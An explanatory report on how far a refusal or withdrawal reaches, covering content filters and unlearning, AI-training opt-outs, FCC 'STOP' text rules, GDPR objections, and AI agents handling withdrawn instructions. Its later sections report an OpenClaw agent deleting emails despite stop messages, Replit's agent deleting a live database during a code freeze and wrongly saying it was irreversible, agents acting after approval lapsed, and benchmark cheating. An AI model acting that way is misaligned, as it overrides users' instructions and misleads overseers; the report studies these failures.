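| Filter for exact phrases | The same wording in future answers | Misses paraphrases |
| Filter for a name | Every answer that names the person | Removes true statements too |
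| Filter for meaning | Equivalent claims in future answers | Makes errors in both directions |
| Correcting or excluding a source | Answers that rely on that source | Does not affect other sources or invented claims |
| Retraining or unlearning | Future answers from that model, in any wording | Often incomplete |

Filters are the closest equivalent to staydown on a platform, and like staydown they handle context poorly. A filter may block an accurate summary of Starbuck's lawsuit, because the summary has to repeat the accusations to say that he denies them. A filter also works only where the company installs it, so another firm running a copy of the model on its own computers can leave the filter out.

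Correcting a source helps when an AI search tool has repeated that source's mistake, but it would not have helped the Munich publisher, because none of the linked pages contained the false connection. The comparison that the Munich court had in mind, in which the company checks whether the cited pages support an answer before displaying it, would work better in that case. It could catch an invented claim in any wording, even before a complaint, but it would miss an error repeated from a cited page.

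Retraining a model without the offending material is expensive, and it may not remove a false claim that the model produced by combining accurate texts about two people. "Unlearning" is a cheaper alternative, in which engineers adjust a trained model so that it no longer produces certain information. In theory this gives the widest scope, because it does not rely on a stored answer or a list of forbidden phrases.

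The evidence on unlearning so far is discouraging. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested existing methods on different expressions of the same knowledge and found that success depended heavily on the form of the examples used for unlearning and often did not carry over to other forms. A model might therefore stop completing a sentence about a person but still reveal the same information when a question is worded differently.

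Unlearning that appears successful may not last. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Before compression, models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have forgotten. After strong compression the figure rose to 83 per cent, so much of the information had evidently been hidden rather than erased.

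Comparable figures for filters on defamatory claims would be more useful to courts, because Volokh's proposal depends on such filters. The Munich and Aachen cases show how easily a false claim reappears in new wording when a company does not block it. But they don't show how well a good filter would work, because Google refused to act in one case and did not promise a specific block in the other.

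### Opting out of AI training

Authors and artists also ask AI companies not to train on their work. These requests, known as opt-outs, raise the problem of location again, because an opt-out can apply to a website or to a work wherever it appears.

In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 4(3) removes this permission if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3, a separate exception for research organisations.

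The directive refers to reserving the use of works, but the most common tool, robots.txt, applies to a whole site or parts of it. It is a text file in which a website's operator tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of the site they should not visit. Suppose a photographer blocks AI crawlers from her website, but a magazine has licensed one of her pictures and a fan has posted it on a forum. If both sites admit the crawlers, her file has no effect on either copy, and she cannot edit the other sites' files. Similarly, the owner of a film cannot protect it everywhere by reporting one address.

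A work-based opt-out would apply to the picture wherever it appears. She could put the reservation in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with an image. Ordinary copies keep this information, but it is lost if a site removes it or someone takes a screenshot. Alternatively, she could enter the picture in a registry, and AI companies would compare their training material with its fingerprint. A registry could recognise copies without metadata, but it would have the same problems as Content ID, including missed edited copies and false ownership claims. Errors would be harder to notice than on YouTube, because nobody is told when a picture is missing from a training dataset.

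Neither kind of opt-out necessarily applies retroactively. A crawler that follows the photographer's new robots.txt file will stay away from then on, but a company may already have a copy of the picture or have trained a model on it.

### Courts on valid reservations

German courts have considered a reservation of rights posted on a third party's website. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit that prepares image datasets for AI training, downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from the website of a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated downloads. Kneschke lost in the Hamburg regional court in 2024 and on appeal in December 2025. The appeal court was not satisfied that software in 2021 could reliably read a reservation written in ordinary language. The outcome may be different for recent copying, because current AI models can easily interpret such a reservation.

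An opt-out can also cover too few actors. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court rejected a claim by the publisher DPG Media against a news-monitoring company, HowardsHome. DPG's robots.txt file had excluded several named AI crawlers, but not the one HowardsHome used. A publisher who lists crawlers individually therefore has to keep adding new ones.

In some cases a rightsholder may not need to opt out. The collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. According to the headnotes of LG München I (2025), decided on 11 November 2025, the mining exception covers copies made while assembling a training dataset but not copies made in training the model, because training does more than prepare for data mining. On that view, a company needs permission for copies made in training even if the songwriter has not opted out.

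The court also held OpenAI responsible for infringing lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Responsibility can shift to a user who provokes the output, but not through simple prompts. An appeal went to the Munich Higher Regional Court. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing August 2026* (2026) reports that GEMA has since won a second case against an AI provider in the same regional court, which applied both American and German copyright law. If higher courts agree, opt-outs will matter mainly for collecting data, while a company that trains on protected songs will need a licence.

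### The EU code of practice and a common standard

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3). A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt. They also promise to respect other machine-readable reservations, including metadata attached to individual works, if a standards body has adopted the format or if it is technically workable, widely used and generally agreed.

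The code supports both kinds of opt-out, but signatories must already respect robots.txt, while a work-based format first has to gain acceptance. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation to establish which formats qualify. Under the copyright chapter, signatories also promise safeguards against infringing outputs after training and a contact point for complaints. A songwriter who opted out too late can therefore still complain about a model's answers, although signatories do not promise to remove the song from the model.

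The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. One draft defines a vocabulary that would let a publisher, for example, refuse AI training but allow ordinary search. Another describes how to express these preferences in robots.txt or in an HTTP header, a line of information that a server sends with a page or file. The group missed its original target of August 2025, and its members still disagreed about the vocabulary at the end of that year.

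A header can carry a separate preference for each picture, which is more precise than a rule for a whole site. But the server that supplies the file also sends the header, so the copy on the fan's forum would carry the forum's preference, not the photographer's. The drafts also leave compliance to the companies that run the crawlers, and any legal force has to come from rules such as Article 4(3).

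## "Stop" replies to text messages: one refusal or all

Someone who replies "STOP" to a text message gives no web address and names no work, so the sender has to decide what the reply covers. A bank customer who replies "STOP" to a payment reminder may want to end only the reminders or every automated message from the bank. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates calls and texts in the United States, adopted a rule under which one "STOP" could end almost all automated messages from the same company. It postponed this part of the rule twice and replaced it with a narrower version on 25 November 2026, so the broad version never applied.

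### Consent to automated calls and texts

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), companies generally need a person's consent before robocalling them. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that "robocall" usually includes texts sent with an autodialer, which is equipment that stores or produces telephone numbers with a random or sequential number generator and dials them. Calls with a recorded or artificial voice also count as robocalls.

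The type of consent required depends on the message's content, as Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adopts New TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2024) notes. A patient who agrees to appointment reminders has given "prior express consent", but a shop that wants to text her advertisements needs her consent in writing.

Emergency calls need no consent, and neither do a short list of messages from banks, including fraud alerts and data breach warnings. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a September draft of the order that replaced the 2024 rule, sets out the conditions of the bank exemption. A bank may send at most three messages per event over three days, and it must stop immediately if the customer opts out.

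### Which ways of saying no count

In 2015 the FCC ruled that people could revoke consent in any reasonable manner that clearly expressed their wish. A federal appeals court upheld this standard, according to Kelley Drye's *FCC Adopts Changes to TCPA Consent Revocation Rules*. The 2024 rule added three methods that always count:

- using an automated voice or key-press menu during a call
- replying to a text with "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" or "unsubscribe"
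- using a website or telephone number that the company provides for the purpose

Other wording could also revoke consent. WilmerHale's *FCC Adopts New Robocall and Robotext Consent Rules Under TCPA* (2024) explains that the FCC or a court would consider all the circumstances in deciding whether the wording was a reasonable way to do so. A customer who wrote "please leave me alone" might therefore have revoked her consent, but she could not be sure that the company's software would recognise it. The company had to honour a revocation within a reasonable time, and at most ten business days.

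Companies complained that staff had to read the unusual replies. One commenter accused some litigants of avoiding the simple opt-out words so that the software would miss their requests and they could sue.

Since 25 November 2026, a company may designate one or more of the three methods as the only valid ones, provided it discloses this clearly in the call or text. If it designates keyword replies, a text saying "please leave me alone" no longer has any legal effect. Money Talks News' *New Robocall and Text Rules Start Nov. 25* (2026) warns that companies may not have to honor an opt-out sent another way. Similarly, American copyright law requires a takedown notice to go to the host's designated agent.

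The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026), which three other consumer groups joined, supported this change as long as the exclusive method was easy, automated and clearly disclosed. The three permitted methods largely meet these conditions. The change mainly hurts people who refuse in their own words, who may not realise that the company can ignore their refusal.

### The revoke-all rule and its postponements

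The 2024 rule provided that a company "may not send additional robocalls and robotexts" once a person had revoked consent. The FCC interpreted this as covering unrelated messages. A customer who replied "STOP" to a payment reminder would also stop receiving appointment reminders and login codes, and the company could send her only messages that did not need consent. Lawyers called this the "revoke-all" provision.

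Commentaries disagree about how the FCC's order affects "STOP" replies to advertisements. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FCC Final Ruling on TCPA Opt Outs* (2024) reads the order to mean that "STOP" in reply to marketing ends only marketing, while the same reply to an informational message ends everything except emergency messages. Mondaq's *FCC Extends Revoke All Consent Rule Effective Date* (2026) gives the example of a customer who stops marketing but still wants bill and appointment messages, which assumes that her reply might end those too. The rule's wording favours the second reading because it does not distinguish marketing from other messages that need consent.

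The starting date moved repeatedly:

| Date | What the FCC did | Start of revoke-all |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2024 | Released the rule | Not yet set |
| 11 October 2024 | Announced a starting date | 11 April 2025 |
| 7 April 2025 | Granted a first waiver | 11 April 2026 |
| 6 January 2026 | Granted a second waiver | 31 January 2027 |
| 30 September 2026 | Voted to replace the provision | Never |

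Banking associations had asked for the first waiver in March 2025. They said it was difficult to change their systems so that an opt-out sent to one business unit would stop messages from all the others. The FCC granted the waiver four days before the deadline, but only for the revoke-all provision. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Grants Limited One Year Extension for TCPA Robocall Revocation Rule Compliance* (2025) notes that the list of opt-out words was still due to take effect on time.

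In October 2025 the FCC considered a draft that proposed deleting the requirement to apply opt-outs broadly, but the notice it adopted only sought ways "to modify" the requirement, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025). The Consumer Federation of America (2025) had defended the automatic opt-out as one of the few ways people can stop unwanted calls without a lawsuit or government help. After the vote, the National Consumer Law Center welcomed the FCC's retreat in *Proposed rule change would have ended the right to tell robocallers to "stop calling"*.

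The FCC granted the second waiver in an order also titled *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). Because the agency might change the rule, it wanted to spare companies the cost of building systems they might never need. Several electricity companies had said they would have to spend substantial sums and coordinate with outside suppliers.

*The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the final vote was 3–0. The new rule took effect on 25 November 2026 and cancelled the January 2027 date.

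### Fraud alerts and other unintended losses

Banks, utilities and health organisations mainly objected that people would lose messages they wanted. Someone who replied "stop" to payment reminders might no longer be told about a power cut or a medical appointment. Utilities added that the law requires them to send certain messages, and that opting out of other messages should not block these.

The American Bankers Association cited a survey in which 62 per cent of respondents were concerned that revoke-all would make their bank stop sending all messages, including fraud alerts. The survey measured how many people worried about this once someone had described it to them, not how many would have lost an alert they needed.

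The fraud-alert example is also weaker than it looks. An exemption let banks send many of these alerts without consent, so a "STOP" in reply to an advertisement or payment reminder did not have to end them. But the exemption covered only mobile numbers that customers had given the bank themselves, and its list of permitted messages did not include ordinary login codes. The FCC has now extended the exemption to numbers from other reliable sources, such as a family member authorised on the account. That change would have solved part of the problem even under revoke-all.

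In September 2025 the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer group, joined the bankers in asking the FCC to revisit the revoke-all provision. The FCC reports that nobody who commented opposed a change. But the Center set two conditions for letting a company apply "STOP" to only one type of message. The message would have to disclose this limit clearly, and the company would have to offer an automated way to stop everything that needed consent.

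The FCC's draft does not impose either condition. It requires companies to disclose how to opt out, but not that an opt-out may cover only some messages. This is a serious gap in the FCC's reasoning, because the agency objected to revoke-all partly on the ground that people might not know one reply would end every message. Under the new rule, people may make the opposite mistake and think one reply has ended every message when it has not.

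### The clarification message

The 2024 rules had a partial answer to the banks' objection, which was to let the sender ask. Suppose a customer receives payment reminders, fraud alerts and advertisements from her bank, all with her consent, and replies "STOP" to a reminder. The procedure was as follows:

1. The bank could send one text confirming her request. If it did so within five minutes, the law presumed that her earlier consent covered this text. A bank that took longer had to show that the delay was reasonable.
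2. Because she had agreed to several categories of message, the bank could use the same text to ask whether she wanted to stop all of them.
3. The text could not contain marketing, so the bank could ask about her fraud alerts but could not offer her a better interest rate for staying.
4. If she answered that she wanted to keep the fraud alerts, the bank could continue sending them.
5. If she did not answer, the bank had to stop every text that needed her consent. It could not send a second text to ask again.

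Manatt's *FCC Adopts Revocation Rules* and Privacy World's *FCC Clarifies and Codifies TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2024) both describe the question as optional. The bank still had good reason to ask it, because under the FCC's default it could not benefit from her silence and could keep sending its other messages only if she answered.

But the customer's silence is ambiguous. She may have meant to stop everything and thought one reply was enough, or she may not have read the second text. If the bank wrongly stops everything, she may never notice that a fraud alert didn't arrive, whereas if it wrongly stops only the reminders, she can see the mistake when the next unwanted text arrives and object again. This favours continuing security messages by default. The case for continuing messages that are merely annoying is much weaker, since she would have to stop each type separately. An AI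 agent faces a similar choice when its user does not answer a question about scope.

The September draft removes the clarification question from the rule. It still allows a text that "merely confirms" the request, with the same five-minute presumption and ban on marketing. A company no longer needs an answer to keep sending other informational messages, so it has little reason to ask. The wording also leaves unclear whether a text that asks a question would still count as a confirmation.

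### The rule since November 2026

The new rule treats informational messages and marketing differently. An informational message is one that contains no advertising or telemarketing.

| Customer's response | 2024 rules as written | Rule since 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "STOP" to a payment reminder | Ends all automated messages that need consent | The company may end only payment reminders |
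| "STOP" to an advertisement | Ends all marketing, and arguably everything else that needs consent | Ends all automated marketing from that company |
| No answer to a clarification question | Ends all texts that need consent | No effect on the company's right to apply the narrow reading |

*FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes the rule for informational messages, under which companies "may" interpret a request as covering only one category, so a bank can still stop everything if it prefers. The FCC presents the change as giving consumers more control, but the company decides how to interpret the request unless it lets the customer choose.

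The FCC's draft also does not define a category. Its examples include payment reminders, fraud alerts and appointment reminders, which are easy to tell apart. But a lender could try to treat "payment due soon" and "payment overdue" as separate categories and require a "STOP" for each. German courts would ask whether the second message repeats what was objectionable about the first, but the draft has no comparable test.

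A "STOP" reply to any automated message that contains an advertisement ends all later automated marketing from that company, whatever the product. The FCC reasons that marketing always needs consent and has no exemptions. If a bank adds a loan offer to a payment reminder, it therefore can't read a "STOP" reply to that message narrowly, at least for marketing.

The FCC is still considering several changes. Many of them come from a joint letter sent in June 2026 by the bankers, the National Consumer Law Center and ACA International, which represents debt collectors. The first round of comments closed on the day the new rule took effect, and replies are due by 28 December.

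The most important proposal would allow the narrow reading only if the company also offered a way to stop everything. REACH, an industry group, objects that the TCPA does not require such an option and that providing one would burden companies. The burden seems modest for a company that already records opt-outs by category, but it could be expensive for large organisations, judging by the banks' trouble with separate business units.

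The letter may also bring back the 2024 treatment of silence. The FCC asks whether the proposed methods would in effect treat a failure to answer a clarification message as a refusal of all future robocalls. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electricity companies, considers that reading of silence too broad. The bankers signed the letter even though they had wanted to avoid accidental opt-outs, but a company that can send a clarification message at least has a chance to prevent them.

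Another proposal in the letter would treat a division as a separate caller if it obtained its own consent and always presented itself under its own name, so a "STOP" to a bank's credit-card division might leave its mortgage division free to text. Under the existing rule for telemarketing calls to homes, a do-not-call request covers an affiliate if the consumer would reasonably expect it to. The electricity companies also want a refusal to apply only to the number that sent it, not to every number on the customer's account. The letter's proposals would also shorten the deadline for honouring requests from ten business days to seven, with exceptions.

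### The European right to object to marketing

The EU's GDPR defines the scope of a refusal by purpose. Under Article 21(2), a person may object at any time, without giving a reason, to the use of her personal data for direct marketing, including related profiling. Once she objects, the data "shall no longer be processed for such purposes" (Article 21(3)). For most other objections under Article 21, she must give reasons based on her particular situation, and the company can continue if it has compelling grounds.

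If a customer objects after receiving a text about loans, the company must also stop using her data to send her emails about insurance or to select her for a postal campaign. It can still send payment reminders needed for her contract, because those serve another purpose. The American marketing rule under the TCPA also covers later advertisements for different products, but only those sent by automated call or text, so it does not require a company that receives a "STOP" to end its marketing emails.

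Defining the scope by purpose avoids dividing messages into categories, but someone still has to identify each message's purpose. A "service update" that recommends a more expensive account is marketing, whatever the company calls it. The company must also tell people about the right clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.

The objection does not expire. To honour it, the company may need to keep a minimal record of the person's contact details on a suppression list, because otherwise it could add her again when it next buys a marketing database. If she asks the company to delete all her data, she may therefore make it harder for the company to keep honouring her objection.

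## How AI agents handle withdrawn instructions

An AI agent needs to record a request such as "don't do that again" to keep honouring it, much as a company needs a suppression list to honour objections to marketing. But the agent may have stored the original instruction in several places, and the user's message does not automatically change all of them.

### Where an agent keeps an instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the sales figures to her colleague Ana every Friday, and later writes "stop sending those to Ana". By default, the language model inside the agent retains nothing from one conversation to the next, as *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) explains. The surrounding software has to store whatever should last and supply it again. By the time the user changes her mind, the instruction may exist in five places:

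| Place | How the instruction lasts | How the withdrawal can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The model rereads earlier messages at each step | The agent is running a series of commands and reads the new message too late |
| Summary of a long conversation | The summary replaces the older messages | The summary omits the withdrawal |
| Saved memory | The software retrieves it in later conversations | The software deletes one copy and keeps another |
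| Scheduled task | The task starts later with its own stored instructions | Nobody edits the schedule |
| Another agent | That agent works from its own copy | Nobody passes the message on |

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* that some systems store the same information in memory as raw messages, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one version leaves the others intact.

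A user who closes an AI agent's app to stop a scheduled task, such as sending an email, may only delay it. In February 2026 Anthropic added recurring tasks to Cowork, its general-purpose agent. According to the product notes that the blogger Willison (2026) quotes, Cowork skips a task if the computer is asleep or the app is closed, then runs it automatically once the computer wakes or the user reopens the app.

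Agents also delegate work. *Slipstream* (2026) describes systems that split a task among sub-agents, which send back shorter results. If a sub-agent is already drafting the email to Ana, it will not see the user's new message unless the main agent forwards it.

### Summaries of long conversations

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation grows long, the software usually has the model summarise it and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. *Slipstream* notes that agent systems now do this routinely and well before the window is full, because models become less accurate as the text gets longer.

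*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) calls such a summary "a prediction about the session's future needs". Some software avoids this prediction by keeping, shortening or dropping entries according to their type and position. A rule that kept every user message would preserve both "stop sending those to Ana" and the request it cancelled, so the model would have to treat the later message as overriding the earlier one.

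*RECAP* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the original task prompt word for word after each compaction, along with a new summary, its latest action and the result. It discards everything else, including the previous summary. In an agent built this way, a request made at the start would survive intact, but a later cancellation would last only as long as each new summary repeated it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about instructions

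OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. Models follow a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as including the Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and wrote in the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, but must still respect what people intend and accept human oversight.

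OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a subsection called "consider context carefully", which explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that the new version includes a principle on cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop the model.

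On this approach, a saved memory is evidence of what the user wants. An old note that Ana receives the figures should count for little once the user has objected. The scope of the objection depends on what the user probably meant.

Interpretation of this kind needs good examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many of the Spec's new examples are too easy, with overdetermined answers that help little with difficult cases. He otherwise regards the new Spec as similar to the old one. OpenAI (2025) had already advised limiting the damage from mistakes by controlling side effects and "staying within bounds".

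Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models that covers how Claude should weigh helpfulness towards its different principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. With several principals, a withdrawal can come from someone other than the person who gave the instruction. If a company has set up an agent to send its customers reminders and one customer says "stop", the agent has to decide whether to end only her reminders or everyone's.

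### An OpenClaw agent deletes its user's email

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to sort her email. She told it to check another inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). But it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox without asking.

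Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts of February 2026 and describes her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini. She killed the agent's processes there by hand, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

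OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule. Yue instead said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her original instruction. If she is right, the agent began deleting emails because the rule was no longer in the text the model was reading.

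Compaction does not explain why the stop messages failed, since she sent them while the agent was working. The screenshot does not show whether the software held them back until the commands finished or the model read them and carried on. Scope was hardly the problem, because although "Do not do that" might be unclear on its own, "Stop don't do anything" covers every action. Particle.news reports that the agent later acknowledged breaking her instructions. That does not prove it had remembered them throughout, because it may only have been responding to her complaint.

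In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the case with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the software compacted it into a summary. A scripted user message such as "continue" then prompted the agent to go on, but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

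Yue's explanation is therefore plausible, but lost memory accounted for only some of the deletions in the experiment. When the simulated user restated the condition straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

### Which instructions survive a summary

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints of different types, such as limits on what an agent may do or disclose. They placed each in the first user message of 50 long conversations and checked whether it was still there after compaction. On average, the tested methods kept 17 per cent of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its retention ranged from 6.7 to 98 per cent depending on the setting. With one compaction method, declaring a constraint important and saying it applied "for the rest of this session" raised retention only from 24 to 37 per cent.

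As a remedy, they tested a small separate model that reads each user message and copies any constraint into a list, which the software attaches to every summary. This preserved more than 90 per cent of the constraints. To handle withdrawals, such a list would also need a way to remove entries, or it would keep rules the user had since lifted.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: it may not copy the original, use the internet, or derive its version from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the software explicitly prompted the model to include constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the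 last, so a lost rule rarely returns.

GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. All three models have successors, which may do better. The lost rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated began cheating before the first compaction.

The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints. The summaries kept 81 per cent of them, far more than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Many of these constraints described the product the user wanted, which a summary must include for the work to continue, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly buried a single side condition in unrelated material.

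Summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, but 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can rediscover a feature by reading its own files, but the files will not show that the user told it not to touch a folder. Many withdrawals are also instructions not to do something. After a user says "stop sending those to Ana", the agent can continue as easily as before, and the user's message is the only record that it should not.

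### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the project was also under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to the live system.

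In a post of 18 July, quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin complained that the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes". He had nevertheless kept working with it the day before, and by that evening it had deleted his production database, which held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze. The agent replied that it had "panicked". SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data* (2025) reports that the agent also said it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

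These replies are weak evidence about the cause, because a model can convincingly explain an action without any record of why it acted. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and could restore the project with one click.

The freeze on code and actions plainly covered deleting a database. The agent's repeated breaches before the deletion, and its ability to quote the directive afterwards, suggest disobedience more than forgetting but do not prove it. Lemkin might have had to declare the freeze again whenever earlier messages dropped out of the agent's view, and he might have reminded the agent of the directive before it quoted it. Whatever the cause, the freeze relied on the agent's compliance, because the agent could still delete live data. Masad said such a deletion "should never be possible",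 and the company began separating databases so that an agent working on an application could not reach the live one.

A user who rolls back a Replit project to undo an agent's mistake may also erase the message telling the agent to stop, if they sent it after the checkpoint they restore. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rollback returns a project to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything after it, including "database changes and AI conversation context".

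### Permissions withdrawn during a task

Newer models usually comply when a withdrawal reaches them in time. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave agents 18 tasks in which they had to prepare a change to a record and then submit it. The agents knew that they could act only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In some runs the agents received no signal, in others they received a notice, and in others they could look up the status themselves. The table shows how often they completed the change without authority:

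| Model | No signal | Notice | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse blocked some runs.)

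The agents often had no way to learn of the change, so the high figures in the first column do not reflect disobedience. The last column is more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12 and often relied on an approval that had lapsed. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice occurred because it had submitted the change together with its preparation, before any notice could arrive.

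Ordinary agent software makes this worse. Santos-Grueiro found that two widely used toolkits, LangChain and OpenHands, do not reread an approval when they carry out the approved action. In one LangChain test, the owner changed the situation after the model requested an action. The software then carried out all 28 pending changes without authority, and the model had no chance to intervene. A security notice for OpenClaw describes a real flaw of the same kind, since fixed, in which a queued action ran even though the user's policy had become stricter in the meantime.

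An agent can act after its permission has ended and still get a high success score. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable permission to three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark. When the permission ended just before the agent acted, four of the five models still made the change in every run. The benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

### Forgetting on request

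A user may also want an agent to forget information it has saved. Xie and colleagues built 50 artificial multi-session conversations containing 135 such requests. Some requests covered a single fact or a combination of facts. Others covered a period of time or a whole category, such as everything medical. A request could also replace a fact with a new one, or cover a conclusion the agent could infer from other facts.

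The researchers tested six memory systems with up to three language models, along with a setup in which the model received the entire history. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the targeted facts even when asked trick questions, keep three unrelated facts, and still be able to learn similar ones. The best combination, the memory system LangMem with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passed two of 135 requests (1.5 per cent), and most passed none.

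One wrong answer fails the whole request in this test, but the separate scores were also poor. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the widely used memory system Mem0 correctly treated the information as gone in only 8.5 per cent of direct questions, and its wrong answers usually repeated it word for word. The simplest system could not delete memories, so it stored the request to forget as another memory.

Other failures went beyond what the user had asked for, much like overblocking on a platform. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted facts nobody had asked it to remove, including the user's street address. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received the whole history, it could not delete anything, but it often claimed not to have information the user had never asked it to forget.

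Replacing a fact looked easier. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62 per cent of the time. But the old value was usually still stored, and the systems often gave it in answer to trick questions.

Deleting a message completely may not remove what it disclosed. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, where other messages together implied each secret without stating it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name its owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. After the researchers deleted every message that stated the secret and everything derived from it, a model could still work out 85 to 99 per cent of the secrets from the remaining messages.

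That figure is an upper estimate, because the researchers gave the model all the relevant clues. Agents that had to find the clues themselves recovered fewer secrets, so a user who asked her own agent might wrongly conclude that it had forgotten. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39 to 76 per cent of the secrets were still recoverable, though deleting five or fewer well-chosen messages would have been enough to prevent recovery. This resembles the problem of equivalent content on platforms, except that here no surviving message is objectionable on its own.

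### No test of how far a withdrawal reaches

None of these studies measures the scope of a withdrawal. Xie and colleagues come closest, with requests that range from one fact to a whole category, but they decided in advance which facts each request covered, and they tested stored personal information rather than later actions. Santos-Grueiro also defined exactly which action each approval covered.

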